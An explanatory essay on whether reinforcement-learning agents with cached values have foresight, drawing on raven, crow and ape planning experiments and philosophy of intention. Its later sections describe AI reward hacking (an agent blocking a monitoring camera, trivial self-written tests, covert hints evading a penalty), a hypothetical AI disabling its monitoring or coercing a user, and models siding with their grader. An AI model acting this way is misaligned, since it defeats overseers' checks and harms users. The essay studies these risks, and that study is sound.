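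In one task, the birds learned in a few trials that dropping a stone into a box released food. They could also find out that three other objects didn't work. The next day, they saw the box with food in it but had no stone. An hour later, in another place, they could take one object from a tray holding the stone and the three useless objects. The box was brought back 15 minutes later.

In the other task, the birds exchanged a token, a bottle cap, for food in 35 trials. They later chose from a similar tray, and the person who traded with them appeared 15 minutes afterwards.

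Kabadayi and Osvath also put a small piece of food on the tray, and the bird could eat it at once instead of taking the stone or token. In the final test, they offered the small piece of food again, but the bird could use its stone or token right away.

| Test, in the order performed | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15-minute delay, small food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
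| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| No delay, small food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

The birds didn't always use what they had chosen. In the first test, they exchanged only 78% of the tokens they took. But they chose the useful item far more often than the 20% or 25% of the time expected from random picking.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons why this was more than habit. The birds got all eight of their first choices across the two tasks right, before they could have been rewarded for choosing correctly in that task. They also chose the stone or token more often when they could use it immediately. If it had simply become attractive in itself, the delay shouldn't have mattered.

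### A simulation that chooses the right tool

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated both experiments using a model with no ability to imagine anything. The simulated animal stores two kinds of number. One is the value w of a stimulus, such as the sight of the box. The other is the value v of responding to a stimulus with a certain behavior, such as taking the stone. After the animal sees stimulus S, performs behavior B and meets stimulus S′, it updates both:

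w(S) ← w(S) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of the new stimulus, which is positive for food and zero for a stone. The stimulus update is TD(0) with a discount factor of 1, where u is the reward and w is the state value. The behavior update learns an action value, but its target uses the value of the next stimulus instead of the value of the best next action, so it is on-policy, like Sarsa.

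The probability of each behavior is proportional to e^(βv), so the animal usually picks the behavior with the highest value but sometimes tries others. Lind set β to 1, the learning rate α to 0.2, and every starting v to 1. The main food was worth 6 and the small food 2. Every behavior except doing nothing reduced the reward by 0.1. Lind used these settings for both species and ran 500 simulated animals through approximately the same training and tests as the real ones.

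We can follow how the stone gains value if we ignore the costs, start every w at 0, and assume that each training trial goes straight from taking the stone, to using it in the box, to getting food. On the first trial, using the stone leads to food worth 6, so the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the second trial, taking the stone leads to a box worth 1.2, so the value of the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24.

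| Training trials | w of the box | w of the stone | v of taking the stone | The same v in a model without w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4.03 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 4.99 | 2.98 | 3.15 | 0.17 |
| 35 | 6.00 | 5.98 | 5.98 | 0.00 |

If the animal has also taken each useless object five times without reward, the value of taking it falls to 0.33. The animal would then choose the stone about 85% of the time after eight training trials, and the token about 99% of the time after 35. The real ravens chose the stone 89% of the time and the token 99%. Lind's full simulation gives somewhat different figures because it includes the costs and the option of doing nothing.

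The last column shows what happened when Lind removed the second kind of memory, the stimulus values w, from the simulation. The simulated animals didn't learn to choose the right object, and they took the small food more and more often. Without stimulus values, only an immediate reward can strengthen a behavior, and taking the stone never brings one.

### How well the simulation fits

The full model reproduced the main patterns. The simulated apes improved over the first two experiments and got worse when they had to switch to the hook. The simulated ravens did well from the start, did worse when the small food appeared, and were nearly perfect when there was no delay. They also did better than the simulated apes, because ravens had more training and had learned that the other objects were useless.

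The simulation fitted some results poorly. It underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone, which Lind attributes to their rich experience with people and objects. It also predicted that a raven would almost never take the small food instead of the token, but the ravens did so in 15 of 56 trials, and one raven did so in half of its trials. Lind takes the simulation to show that self-control can come from learning, but the real ravens showed less self-control than the simulated ones.

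Lind also models the ape experiment as a choice of one object out of four, but according to Osvath and Persson, the apes could take as many objects as they liked. The figures are therefore a looser comparison for apes than for ravens.

The simulation fit worst in an experiment where an ape got a reward for bringing the hook back without using it. Mulcahy and Call designed this experiment to rule out conditioning. They reasoned that an ape that had only learned to carry the hook for a reward should do as well as before. The real apes hardly ever brought the hook, which they took as evidence of planning in the other experiments. The simulated apes brought it more often. Lind replies that the real apes may not have connected the hook with a reward that came much later and without their using it, and that two of the four never attempted the task.

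In the simulation's delay tests, taking the stone from the tray brought no food by itself. The reward came when the bird later picked up the stone again and used it. The simulated raven therefore takes the stone because earlier training made taking it valuable, and it doesn't have to learn that value from a reward 17 hours later. On the first trial, it would probably make the same choice even if the box were never coming back.

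Lind concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning as a full explanation of the two studies' results. The simulated ravens meet Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of planning, so anyone who accepts that definition should either call the simulated ravens planners or add a condition about how the animal reaches its choice.

### What the experimenters answer

The eight correct first choices show that the ravens didn't need rewards during the test to choose correctly at first. Cached values could also explain these choices, since training had already made the stone and token valuable. Later rewards could then keep those values high. Lind suggests giving no rewards during tests, as in outcome devaluation. This would prevent new learning, but the values from training would remain.

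A learned value could also explain the effect of the delay. Lind attributes the effect to how often choosing the right object led to a reward, which was every time in the final test but only every second time before. Discounting would have a similar effect if the birds could tell the two situations apart, and they may have been able to because in the final test they had just walked past the box or the trader. With a discount factor of 0.95 per minute, food worth 6 is worth 2.8 after a 15-minute delay, only slightly more than a small food worth 2. Without the delay it is worth nearly 6.

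The same discounting would make food 17 hours away worth almost nothing, yet the ravens chose the right objects in the overnight test. This result is consistent with cached values, because training had paired the objects with immediate food and the overnight test offered no small food reward to compete with them.

Osvath and Persson had argued against association earlier, citing an experiment by the primatologists Dufour and Sterck, who trained chimpanzees heavily to exchange an object for food. The chimpanzees understood the exchange, but they didn't collect the object when they could exchange it only an hour later. If apes simply took whatever had earned them the most rewards, Osvath and Persson argue, these chimpanzees should have collected the object.

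But Osvath and Persson also suggest that an object lying on the floor may not prompt an exchange when no human is present, and a value tied to the human's presence would fail for the same reason. They repeated the test with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that were used to trading with people. The apes succeeded whether or not a human was there when they chose. With so few animals, we can't tell why the two studies disagree.

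Monkeys have mostly failed these tests. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques didn't save objects for a later exchange, and long-tailed macaques learned to carry a tool for later use only after extensive training. These monkeys can all learn by association, so an associative account needs something else to explain why they do worse than apes and ravens. Lind suggests looking at how much a species explores, what behaviors it has available, and what it pays attention to.

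The dispute continues. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, denies that the raven experiment demonstrates planning. Osvath and Kabadayi (2019), in *A theory stuck in evolutionary and historical time*, argue that a rival theory of how animals think about time is based partly on an incorrect description of their own results.

### When every tool has earned a reward

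A simple cached value should fail when several objects have earned rewards and the right one depends on what is coming. Children under five failed a test of this kind in 2018. They saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both been valuable, only one of which could solve it. They remembered the problem but chose at random. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) cites this as evidence that association can be enough to pass an ordinary spoon test.

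Boeckle and colleagues gave crows the stricter test. The team, which included Suddendorf and Nicola Clayton from opposite sides of the debate, registered its plan in advance. The crows learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then practiced a fixed sequence with only the tube. They saw the tube with food in it, chose one of five objects in another compartment five minutes later, and got access to the tube ten minutes after that.

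In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser. They could choose from the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball and a piece of apple, which they liked less than the meat in the apparatus. During practice, the stick had led to food more often than the other tools, so a crow that simply took the most rewarded tool would take the stick.

Nine crows started training and four reached the test. Three of the four chose the right tool in 9, 7 and 7 of ten trials, and the fourth chose it in 3. Chance would give 2. The first three still did better than chance if we assume they ignored the ball and the apple.

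This rules out choosing by one fixed value per object, but the crow could still be using cached values if its state includes the apparatus it saw five minutes ago. In earlier training, the crows had earned food by using a stone at the platform and a hook at the dispenser. A crow that remembered seeing the platform could therefore give the stone a high value without imagining what would happen next, much as the agent that Akam and colleagues described used the result of its last trial.

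Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning, but they think it unlikely given the two delays and the new combinations. To test for it, they suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. A crow that only matched tools to the last apparatus it saw would still take the stone, while one that understood the consequences should take the apple.

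The experiment drew a published critique, and the team replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021). Davies and Clayton still rank the experiment among the strongest evidence for planning in animals, though they call the evidence as a whole highly controversial.

Results from experiments that require several steps are also harder to explain simply. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, crows had to use one tool to get another, which they then used to get food. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020) describes them as planning up to three steps ahead, with the parts of the problem out of sight of each other. One crow, Saturn, made no errors in 20 trials but got only 3 out of 10 in the test by Boeckle and colleagues, so success on one kind of planning task doesn't guarantee success on another.

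Making a tool in advance is another possible sign of planning. In *Apes produce tools for future use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) gave chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans limited time at an apparatus that required eight tools, one tool or none. The apes made tools before they got access, mainly when the task required them. This behavior is harder to explain by the value of a familiar object, though the apes could also have learned to value making tools in that situation.

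### Acting for a need not yet felt

Cached values can pass a test of the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis with enough experience. Suppose a jay that is full in the evening stores some food and finds it in the morning, when it is hungry and eating gives a reward of 1. If the discount factor over the night is 0.9, the cached value of storing food in the evening settles at 0.9, even though the bird isn't hungry then. Cached values should fail only if the bird has never benefited from storing food under those conditions.

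The salt-deprived rats that suddenly approached the salt lever had never felt a need for salt before, but they already felt it when they saw the lever, so their behavior doesn't show that they can anticipate a future need.

Davies and Clayton report that western scrub-jays stored food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast. Canada jays didn't do this in a similar experiment. Scrub-jays and Eurasian jays also seemed to store food for a future need that differed from their present one. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, explains that these experiments rely on a bird tiring of a food it has just eaten while still wanting others. The Eurasian jays appeared to store what they would want later, even when they didn't want it at the time.

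Jays store food in the wild, so Osvath and Kabadayi's definition excludes these results, even though they are among the best evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis. Lind's model doesn't explain them, because it has no way to represent hunger or other changing needs. Lind suggests treating each need as an internal stimulus, which would let the animal learn separate values for each one.

In tests on mammals, squirrel monkeys appeared to act for a future need, but rats and rhesus macaques didn't. Davies and Clayton add that some critics don't accept these tests as evidence of human-like foresight, and that some findings have failed to replicate.

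### Brain activity before a choice

Recordings from rats give more direct evidence about whether an animal represents a possible future. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is in a particular location. In one experiment that Davies and Clayton review, rats received a mild shock in one part of a track. When they later approached that part, the cells for the places between them and the shock zone fired in order, and the rats avoided the zone. In another experiment, such sequences predicted the route a rat was about to take to a remembered goal, even when the route was new.

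This looks much more like lookahead than anything we can see in a raven's choice of a stone. But the rat may use the sequence to update stored values, as Dyna does when it replays remembered steps, rather than to choose. To find out which, researchers would have to interrupt the sequence just before a choice and check whether the choice changes.

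## Whether cached values count as foresight or show intention

Even if researchers proved that a raven picks the stone only because of a cached value, they could still disagree about whether the raven has foresight, because knowing the mechanism doesn't settle what counts as foresight. Each side has an argument whose premises we can check one at a time.

### The case for

The argument that cached values can amount to foresight has three premises:

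- Foresight is a correct expectation of later consequences that guides action.
- A cached value is an expectation of later consequences, because future reward makes it right or wrong.
- A cached value guides action.

The definition of foresight is too broad. If we filled a table with random numbers, and the entry for going on from s1 happened to be 0.656, the agent would have a correct expectation that guided its action, but nobody would credit it with foresight. We can fix the definition by requiring the expectation to come from a process that tends to make it correct. Temporal-difference learning is such a process, at least when the conditions for convergence hold.

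Future reward makes a cached value right or wrong. In the row of five states, the trained agent stores 0.656 for going on. When the exit's reward falls to 0.2, that number still perfectly summarizes what the agent has experienced from s1, but it is now wrong as an estimate of future return. A mere record of the past would still be correct, so the cached value is an expectation. It is a narrow one, because it covers only the average return under a particular policy.

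Cached values guide an agent that compares them when it chooses, but not the actor whose critic we deleted or a language model whose developers discarded the critic after training. The latter two have only tendencies to act, with no expectation that could be correct. By this argument, they lack foresight even if they make the same choices as an agent with action values.

### The case against

The opposing argument also has three premises:

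- Foresight must represent what will happen.
- A cached value does not represent what will happen.
- A cached value only summarizes the past.

Cached values come from past experience, but so does a planner's model, so their origin doesn't rule them out as foresight. A cached value can even predict reward from a state that has never led to one. In the eight-episode example, TD(0) gave state A a value of 0.75, although the only visit to A had ended without a reward.

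A cached value represents how much reward will come, but not what the reward will be. The agents in the pellet world and the coin world have identical tables, so their values don't represent food or money. In the same way, a person can foresee a restaurant bill of about $60 without knowing what anyone will order.

So the premise that a cached value represents nothing about the future is false if representing an amount of future reward is enough. If foresight must represent events, the premise is true, but that stricter requirement needs a reason. One practical reason is that someone who foresees events can warn others about them or notice that one of them no longer matters, while an agent with only the number 0.656 can do neither. This is a good reason to distinguish foresight of what will happen from foresight of how well things will go, and accurate cached values can give an agent only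 the second kind.

### Guided by the future or driven by the past

Psychologists have had a version of this dispute for more than a century. In *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past*, Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) argue that people and intelligent animals guide their behavior by prospection, the representation of possible futures. These representations exist now, so nothing in the future acts on the present. Prospection consists of generating and evaluating these representations, which in their minimal form are conditionals, "If X, then Y".

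An action value is roughly a conditional, such as "if the agent goes on from s1, then it can expect 0.656." But the "then" part contains an amount instead of a future state, and the agent looks the conditional up instead of generating it. Seligman and colleagues also hold that what people do often depends on possibilities that have never occurred, but a table has no useful entry for an action the agent has never tried.

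William James took the opposite view in 1890, arguing that when an animal repeats an instinctive act, its apparent foresight of the result is just a memory triggered by the circumstances. Reading a cached value is similar because the agent needs only the present state to retrieve it, but the value isn't a memory of any particular event.

The dispute became sharpest over avoidance learning. In a typical experiment, a tone starts and a shock follows five seconds later. An animal soon learns to jump over a barrier when it hears the tone, which stops the tone and prevents the shock. Behaviorists thought the tone had become frightening and its ending rewarded the jump. They denied that the animal expected anything. Their opponents thought it had learned to expect a shock if it stayed.

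A temporal-difference learner shows that both sides could be partly right. Suppose that each second is one step, the shock gives a reward of −1 on the fifth step, and the discount factor is 0.9. When the tone starts, staying is worth −0.656 and jumping is worth 0 if we ignore the effort, so the agent jumps. It has an expectation about a harm that never arrives, but no representation of a shock. If the experimenter disconnected the shock, the agent would keep jumping, because it would never stay long enough to find out.

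Some of the evidence that Seligman and colleagues use against behaviorism is therefore weaker against cached values. In one experiment, rats learned to turn left in a maze for food. After brain surgery made left turns impossible, they turned 270 degrees to the right instead. The rats can't have been repeating a stored muscle movement, but they might have stored a high value for the left arm of the maze and known which movements would take them there.

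In another experiment, a tone often came with a shock, but shocks were just as likely without the tone, and the animals did not learn to fear it. Seligman and colleagues take this as a sign that animals learn conditional probabilities. Learning from prediction errors can also explain the result. The cage itself comes to predict the shocks, so no prediction error remains from which the animals could learn to fear the tone.

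In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett classifies creatures by how they test possible actions. A Skinnerian creature, named after the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, tries actions in the world and repeats those that are rewarded. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tries them in an inner model of the world and rejects the bad ones. A Q-learner is Skinnerian. In the cliff grid, it learns about the penalty for falling off the cliff by receiving it.

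Other temporal-difference agents fit the scheme less neatly. TD-Gammon rejected bad moves before making them, like a Popperian creature, but it learned to recognize them by playing hundreds of thousands of games. Dyna tries actions in a model, but it can do this between choices. The scheme does capture well whether an agent makes its mistakes in a model or in the world, which matters most when the first real mistake would be fatal.

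The value estimates could have foresight even though the TD update rule is a simple formula without any. Similarly, a tide table can give the correct height for tomorrow even though the formula used to calculate it involves no understanding of the sea.

The objection does rule out explaining an untried strategy's high value by its future usefulness, because the updating rule corrects estimates only in response to errors that have already occurred. A neural network may still give an untried strategy a high value because it resembles something that worked.

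### Three hard cases

A chess master can tell at a glance that White is in trouble, and people say that such a player sees danger coming. If that judgment comes from thousands of earlier games, it looks like a cached value, so it seems we should say that a trained agent has foresight too.

But a master who is asked about the danger can usually name a threat or work one out, and our praise may depend on that. If a player lost this ability and could only sense that a position was bad, we would still admire the player's judgment, but we would hesitate to say that the player foresaw a particular attack. A quick judgment may also involve some lookahead. Leela's network picks a move in a single pass, and researchers found information about later moves inside it.

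Suppose next that a planner works out the best move for each of the 25 cells in the grid, and we copy the moves onto a card. An agent that follows the card goes west from the cell below B, as the planner would. This move is right because of a reward the agent can't see, but the agent has no expectations, so it doesn't meet even the generous definition of foresight. The foresight seems to be the planner's, just as a patient who follows a doctor's schedule benefits from the doctor's foresight.

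A trained agent's table can produce the same 25 moves even if no planner was ever involved. We must then either credit the agent with some foresight or accept that behavior can suit the future without anyone having foreseen it. Natural selection has already produced behavior of the second kind, such as a squirrel burying nuts by instinct. Unlike the squirrel's instinct and the card, the trained agent has value estimates that can be checked against later rewards, so if it is still learning, it can discover that a move is no longer worthwhile.

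In the hardest case, two agents have learned the row of five states. One plans through the row with a one-step model, and the other compares 0.656 with 0.5. Both always go on from s1, and they receive the same rewards during training. When both reach the exit and find that its reward has fallen to 0.2, the planner switches to the early reward at once, while the other agent needs six more passes to switch.

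Even before the change, the two agents differed in how they would respond to it. Both had foresight during training if we define it by behavior in the situations that have come up so far, but only the planner ever had it if we define it by mechanism. To predict what the agents will do in new situations, we need to know about the mechanism, which we can't infer from the training rewards.

The rewards can't have selected one mechanism over the other either. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behavior that gets the pattern selected. If two patterns lead to the same behavior, the outcome depends on which was more likely to arise, for example because it is simpler.

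### Four meanings of a long horizon

An agent trained with a long horizon may seem certain to have foresight. But "horizon" can refer to at least four things:

- the discount factor
- the length of an episode
- the depth of lookahead when the agent chooses
- the reach of the agent's goals, or how far away the outcomes are that it is trying to bring about.

| Agent | Horizon set by the discount factor | Episode | Lookahead when choosing |
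|---|---|---|---|
| Row of five states, with action values | 10 steps | 5 steps | None |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | Unlimited | One game | Its own next move |
| Sokoban agent | About 33 steps | One level | Whole routes for boxes |

The table has no column for the reach of an agent's goals because we can't determine that from the design. The other three properties vary independently. TD-Gammon 1.0 took the whole game into account but searched only one move ahead. A planner with a discount factor of 0.5 could simulate a hundred steps while giving the last one practically no weight. A high discount factor therefore means that training takes distant outcomes into account, but not necessarily that the agent represents them.

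The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of "episode." The intuitive episode is whatever unit seems natural to the designers, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pressures the system to care about consequences. Designers can easily assume that the two are the same when they aren't.

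Language models, for example, are trained to predict the next token, but Carlsmith points out that this training also adjusts how they process the present token according to how much that helps with predicting later ones. The incentivized episode is therefore longer than one token.

In a stranger example, an agent chooses once a day between taking a reward of 1 and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. The designers treat each day as a separate episode and ignore later rewards, so taking the 1 is better on any given day. David Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that simple policy-gradient agents learned to take it, as expected. But Q-learning agents sometimes learned to give. In one set of five, three learned to take the 1, and two gave the 10 away almost 90% of the time.

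Carlsmith tentatively attributes this to the agent's estimates, each of which reflects the average reward on days when the agent chose that action. An agent that has been generous usually starts the day with 10 from the day before, and its estimate for giving includes that 10. The agent benefits its successors although its objective excludes them and it represents nothing about tomorrow. If its state included yesterday's choice, it could compare 11 for taking with 10 for giving on days after it gave, and the effect should disappear.

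Goals can also extend beyond the incentivized episode. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might learn to want gold coins only during those ten minutes, or for all time. Either goal could lead to the same reward, so training would not necessarily correct the more ambitious one. Similarly, evolution shaped humans over only a few billion years, yet some people try to influence what happens in a trillion years.

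We can't infer from an agent's training horizon how far into the future its goals extend. An agent trained with a long horizon may have learned only good reactions, while training with a short horizon may still produce a goal with no time limit. But the agent would need more than a cached value to pursue such a goal competently, because nothing in its training would have corrected its estimates of what happens beyond that short horizon.

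### From foresight to intention

An agent can foresee an outcome without intending it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money. Bob knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it.

Under their definition, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire.

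The definition also applies to means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip getting them if they were certain to arrive anyway. When an agent has several reasons for acting, we suppose that all the outcomes are guaranteed together, leaving out any that don't affect its choice.

Ward and colleagues built on an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which also fixes the outcome and compares alternatives but requires an intended result to be the best possible one for the agent. This requirement fails for a video recommender whose reward depends on viewing time. The best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender can't influence. Under the earlier definition, the recommender therefore intends the viewing only when the user falls asleep, whereas under the newer one it intends the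 viewing only when its recommendations affect whether the user watches.

We can apply the newer definition to the row of five states. Suppose an agent that took the early reward would also receive the exit's reward of 1 at the usual time. Taking the early reward would then be worth 0.5 + 0.656 = 1.156. This is more than the 0.656 for going on, so under this definition, an agent that goes on because it understands the row intends to get the exit's reward.

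In its original form, however, the definition applies to the world as the agent believes it to be. It needs this feature to handle cases like Louis's. On his way to murder his uncle, Louis accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle, but he didn't intend to kill him that way. An agent with only action values has no beliefs about the exit as a separate outcome, so we can't guarantee the exit in the world as the agent believes it to be, and the agent has no intentions of this kind.

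Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioral version, which doesn't require knowing the agent's beliefs. We change the environment to guarantee the outcome and observe whether the agent changes its behavior. This resembles contingency degradation, in which a rat gets food whether or not it presses the lever.

In the row of five, a planner that learned about the guarantee would immediately take the early reward. A frozen agent with cached values would always keep going, so it doesn't intend to get the exit's reward. An agent that was still learning would keep going at first, then switch to the early reward after trying it a few times. Whether that agent passes this test for intention depends on whether we count the learning process as part of the agent.

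Ward and colleagues apply the behavioral version to CoinRun. The original agent ignored even a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. The agent with more varied training changed course, and Ward and colleagues conclude it intended to get the coin.

But an agent could pass this test with cached values alone. It sees the coin, and varied training could have given it a suitable value for each position. The test shows that the agent's behavior depends on the outcome, but not that the agent imagines it. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral version agrees with the belief-based one if the agent responds optimally to every possible change and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet this condition, and a handful of tests can't show that one does.

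In one experiment, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about taking aspirin, and the model urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin. The model therefore seems to have intended to get an ambulance to the user.

In another test, the model translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the danger more obvious, but the test, applied mechanically, implies that the model had originally intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers had to change the prompt to guarantee an outcome, and such a change can affect the model's response in many other ways.

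### Exploits that need no foresight

These distinctions matter for AI safety because an AI system can carry out a harmful strategy over many steps without foreseeing where it leads. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a strategy its designers don't want. The strategy must include at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient alone.

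In the simplest of their three tests, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, and each step costs 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route took 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera took 30, the returns without discounting would be 0.90 and 1.70.

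When training took enough later steps into account, the agent learned to block the camera. It chose its actions from a table, without lookahead. Farquhar and colleagues calculated that table from a complete description of the grid, so it is more like the card copied from a planner than an animal's memory. But Q-learning would converge to the same choices if it tried every action often enough.

The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It received a reward for correct test cases, whether or not they covered the problem well. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial test cases, which were easier for its program to pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

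In the last test, the model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, and another model penalized any mention of it. The trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. At first this exploit needed little coordination between the two steps, but a better one that did need coordination appeared later in training.

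The results of the Gemini experiments can be explained without foresight, since reward from the later step could strengthen whatever the model happened to do in the earlier one. The experiments can't rule foresight out, however, because a language model could have worked out these tricks in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues propose preventing this by training each step only on its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. To make the agent useful over longer periods, an overseer adds a reward for steps that seem likely to help later. The agent's apparent foresight then comes from the overseer's judgment. With this method, the model wrote better test cases and didn't use nationality, and the agent on the grid left the camera alone.

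The overseer must judge the plan without seeing how it turns out. When the researchers instead based approval of the loan summaries on the decisions that a frozen model made from them, the hints about nationality returned. The method also doesn't prevent exploits that need only one step, such as writing a program that simply contains the expected answers. It would probably prevent some brilliant strategies too. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players at first.

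Myopic training removes the reward for setting up a later exploit but not the ability to plan one. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might still pursue such an exploit because of other parts of its training.

Reward alone is a much weaker explanation for an exploit the system has never practiced. Suppose an AI system behaves well throughout training, then gets access to its monitoring controls for the first time and disables the monitoring through a series of steps that work on the first attempt. It could not have learned this sequence from past reward. It might have generalized from similar tasks, but success over many unfamiliar steps would suggest that it had a model of the situation and used some form of lookahead, either inside the network or in written reasoning.

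A system that keeps learning can also reach an extreme strategy gradually. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, an online post about how reinforcement learning shapes reasoning, imagines an AI whose reward depends on a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might plan from the start to force the user to exercise. Or it might apply a little pressure by chance, get a higher reward, and apply more, until it was threatening the user's life. The final behavior could look equally calculated either way, so we would need the AI's training history to tell which had happened. The gradual route would give people more chances to notice.

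### Whether varied training favors general strategies

If training covers only a few situations, an agent can do well with a separate reaction for each. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would instead produce reward-seeking, in which a system habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Reward-seeking is a general strategy that could replace many separate reactions, though it isn't the same as foresight.

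In the model, a system can approach each task either by thinking about reward or by using a skill specific to that task. When an approach succeeds, the system uses it more often and gets better at it, and some of the improvement transfers to similar tasks. If a fixed amount of training is spread over 100 tasks, each task-specific skill gets only a hundredth of the practice, while a general approach such as reward-seeking can benefit from all of it. As the number of tasks grows, reward-seeking can become the more common approach even if it was very rare at the start.

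This conclusion depends on assuming that thinking about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The post calls several of the model's other assumptions unrealistic. It also notes that, in the extreme case, a system could memorize a good action for every training situation without representing reward at all. Another commenter points out that arithmetic generalizes well too, so a general skill need not involve reward-seeking.

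*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. The researchers tested it on several ways of training language models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

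The same reasoning might apply to lookahead. When every Sokoban level is new, a table of moves is of little use, but a way of working out routes still helps. But lookahead takes computation, and a network may find a general rule that works without lookahead. We therefore can't use the prediction about general strategies to estimate how often varied training will produce planning.

Experiments on reward-seeking have given mixed results. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. This resembles the behavioral test for intention, because the researchers changed what the model believed about an outcome and looked for a change in what it did.

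vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models had different training, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't make every language model favor its grader.
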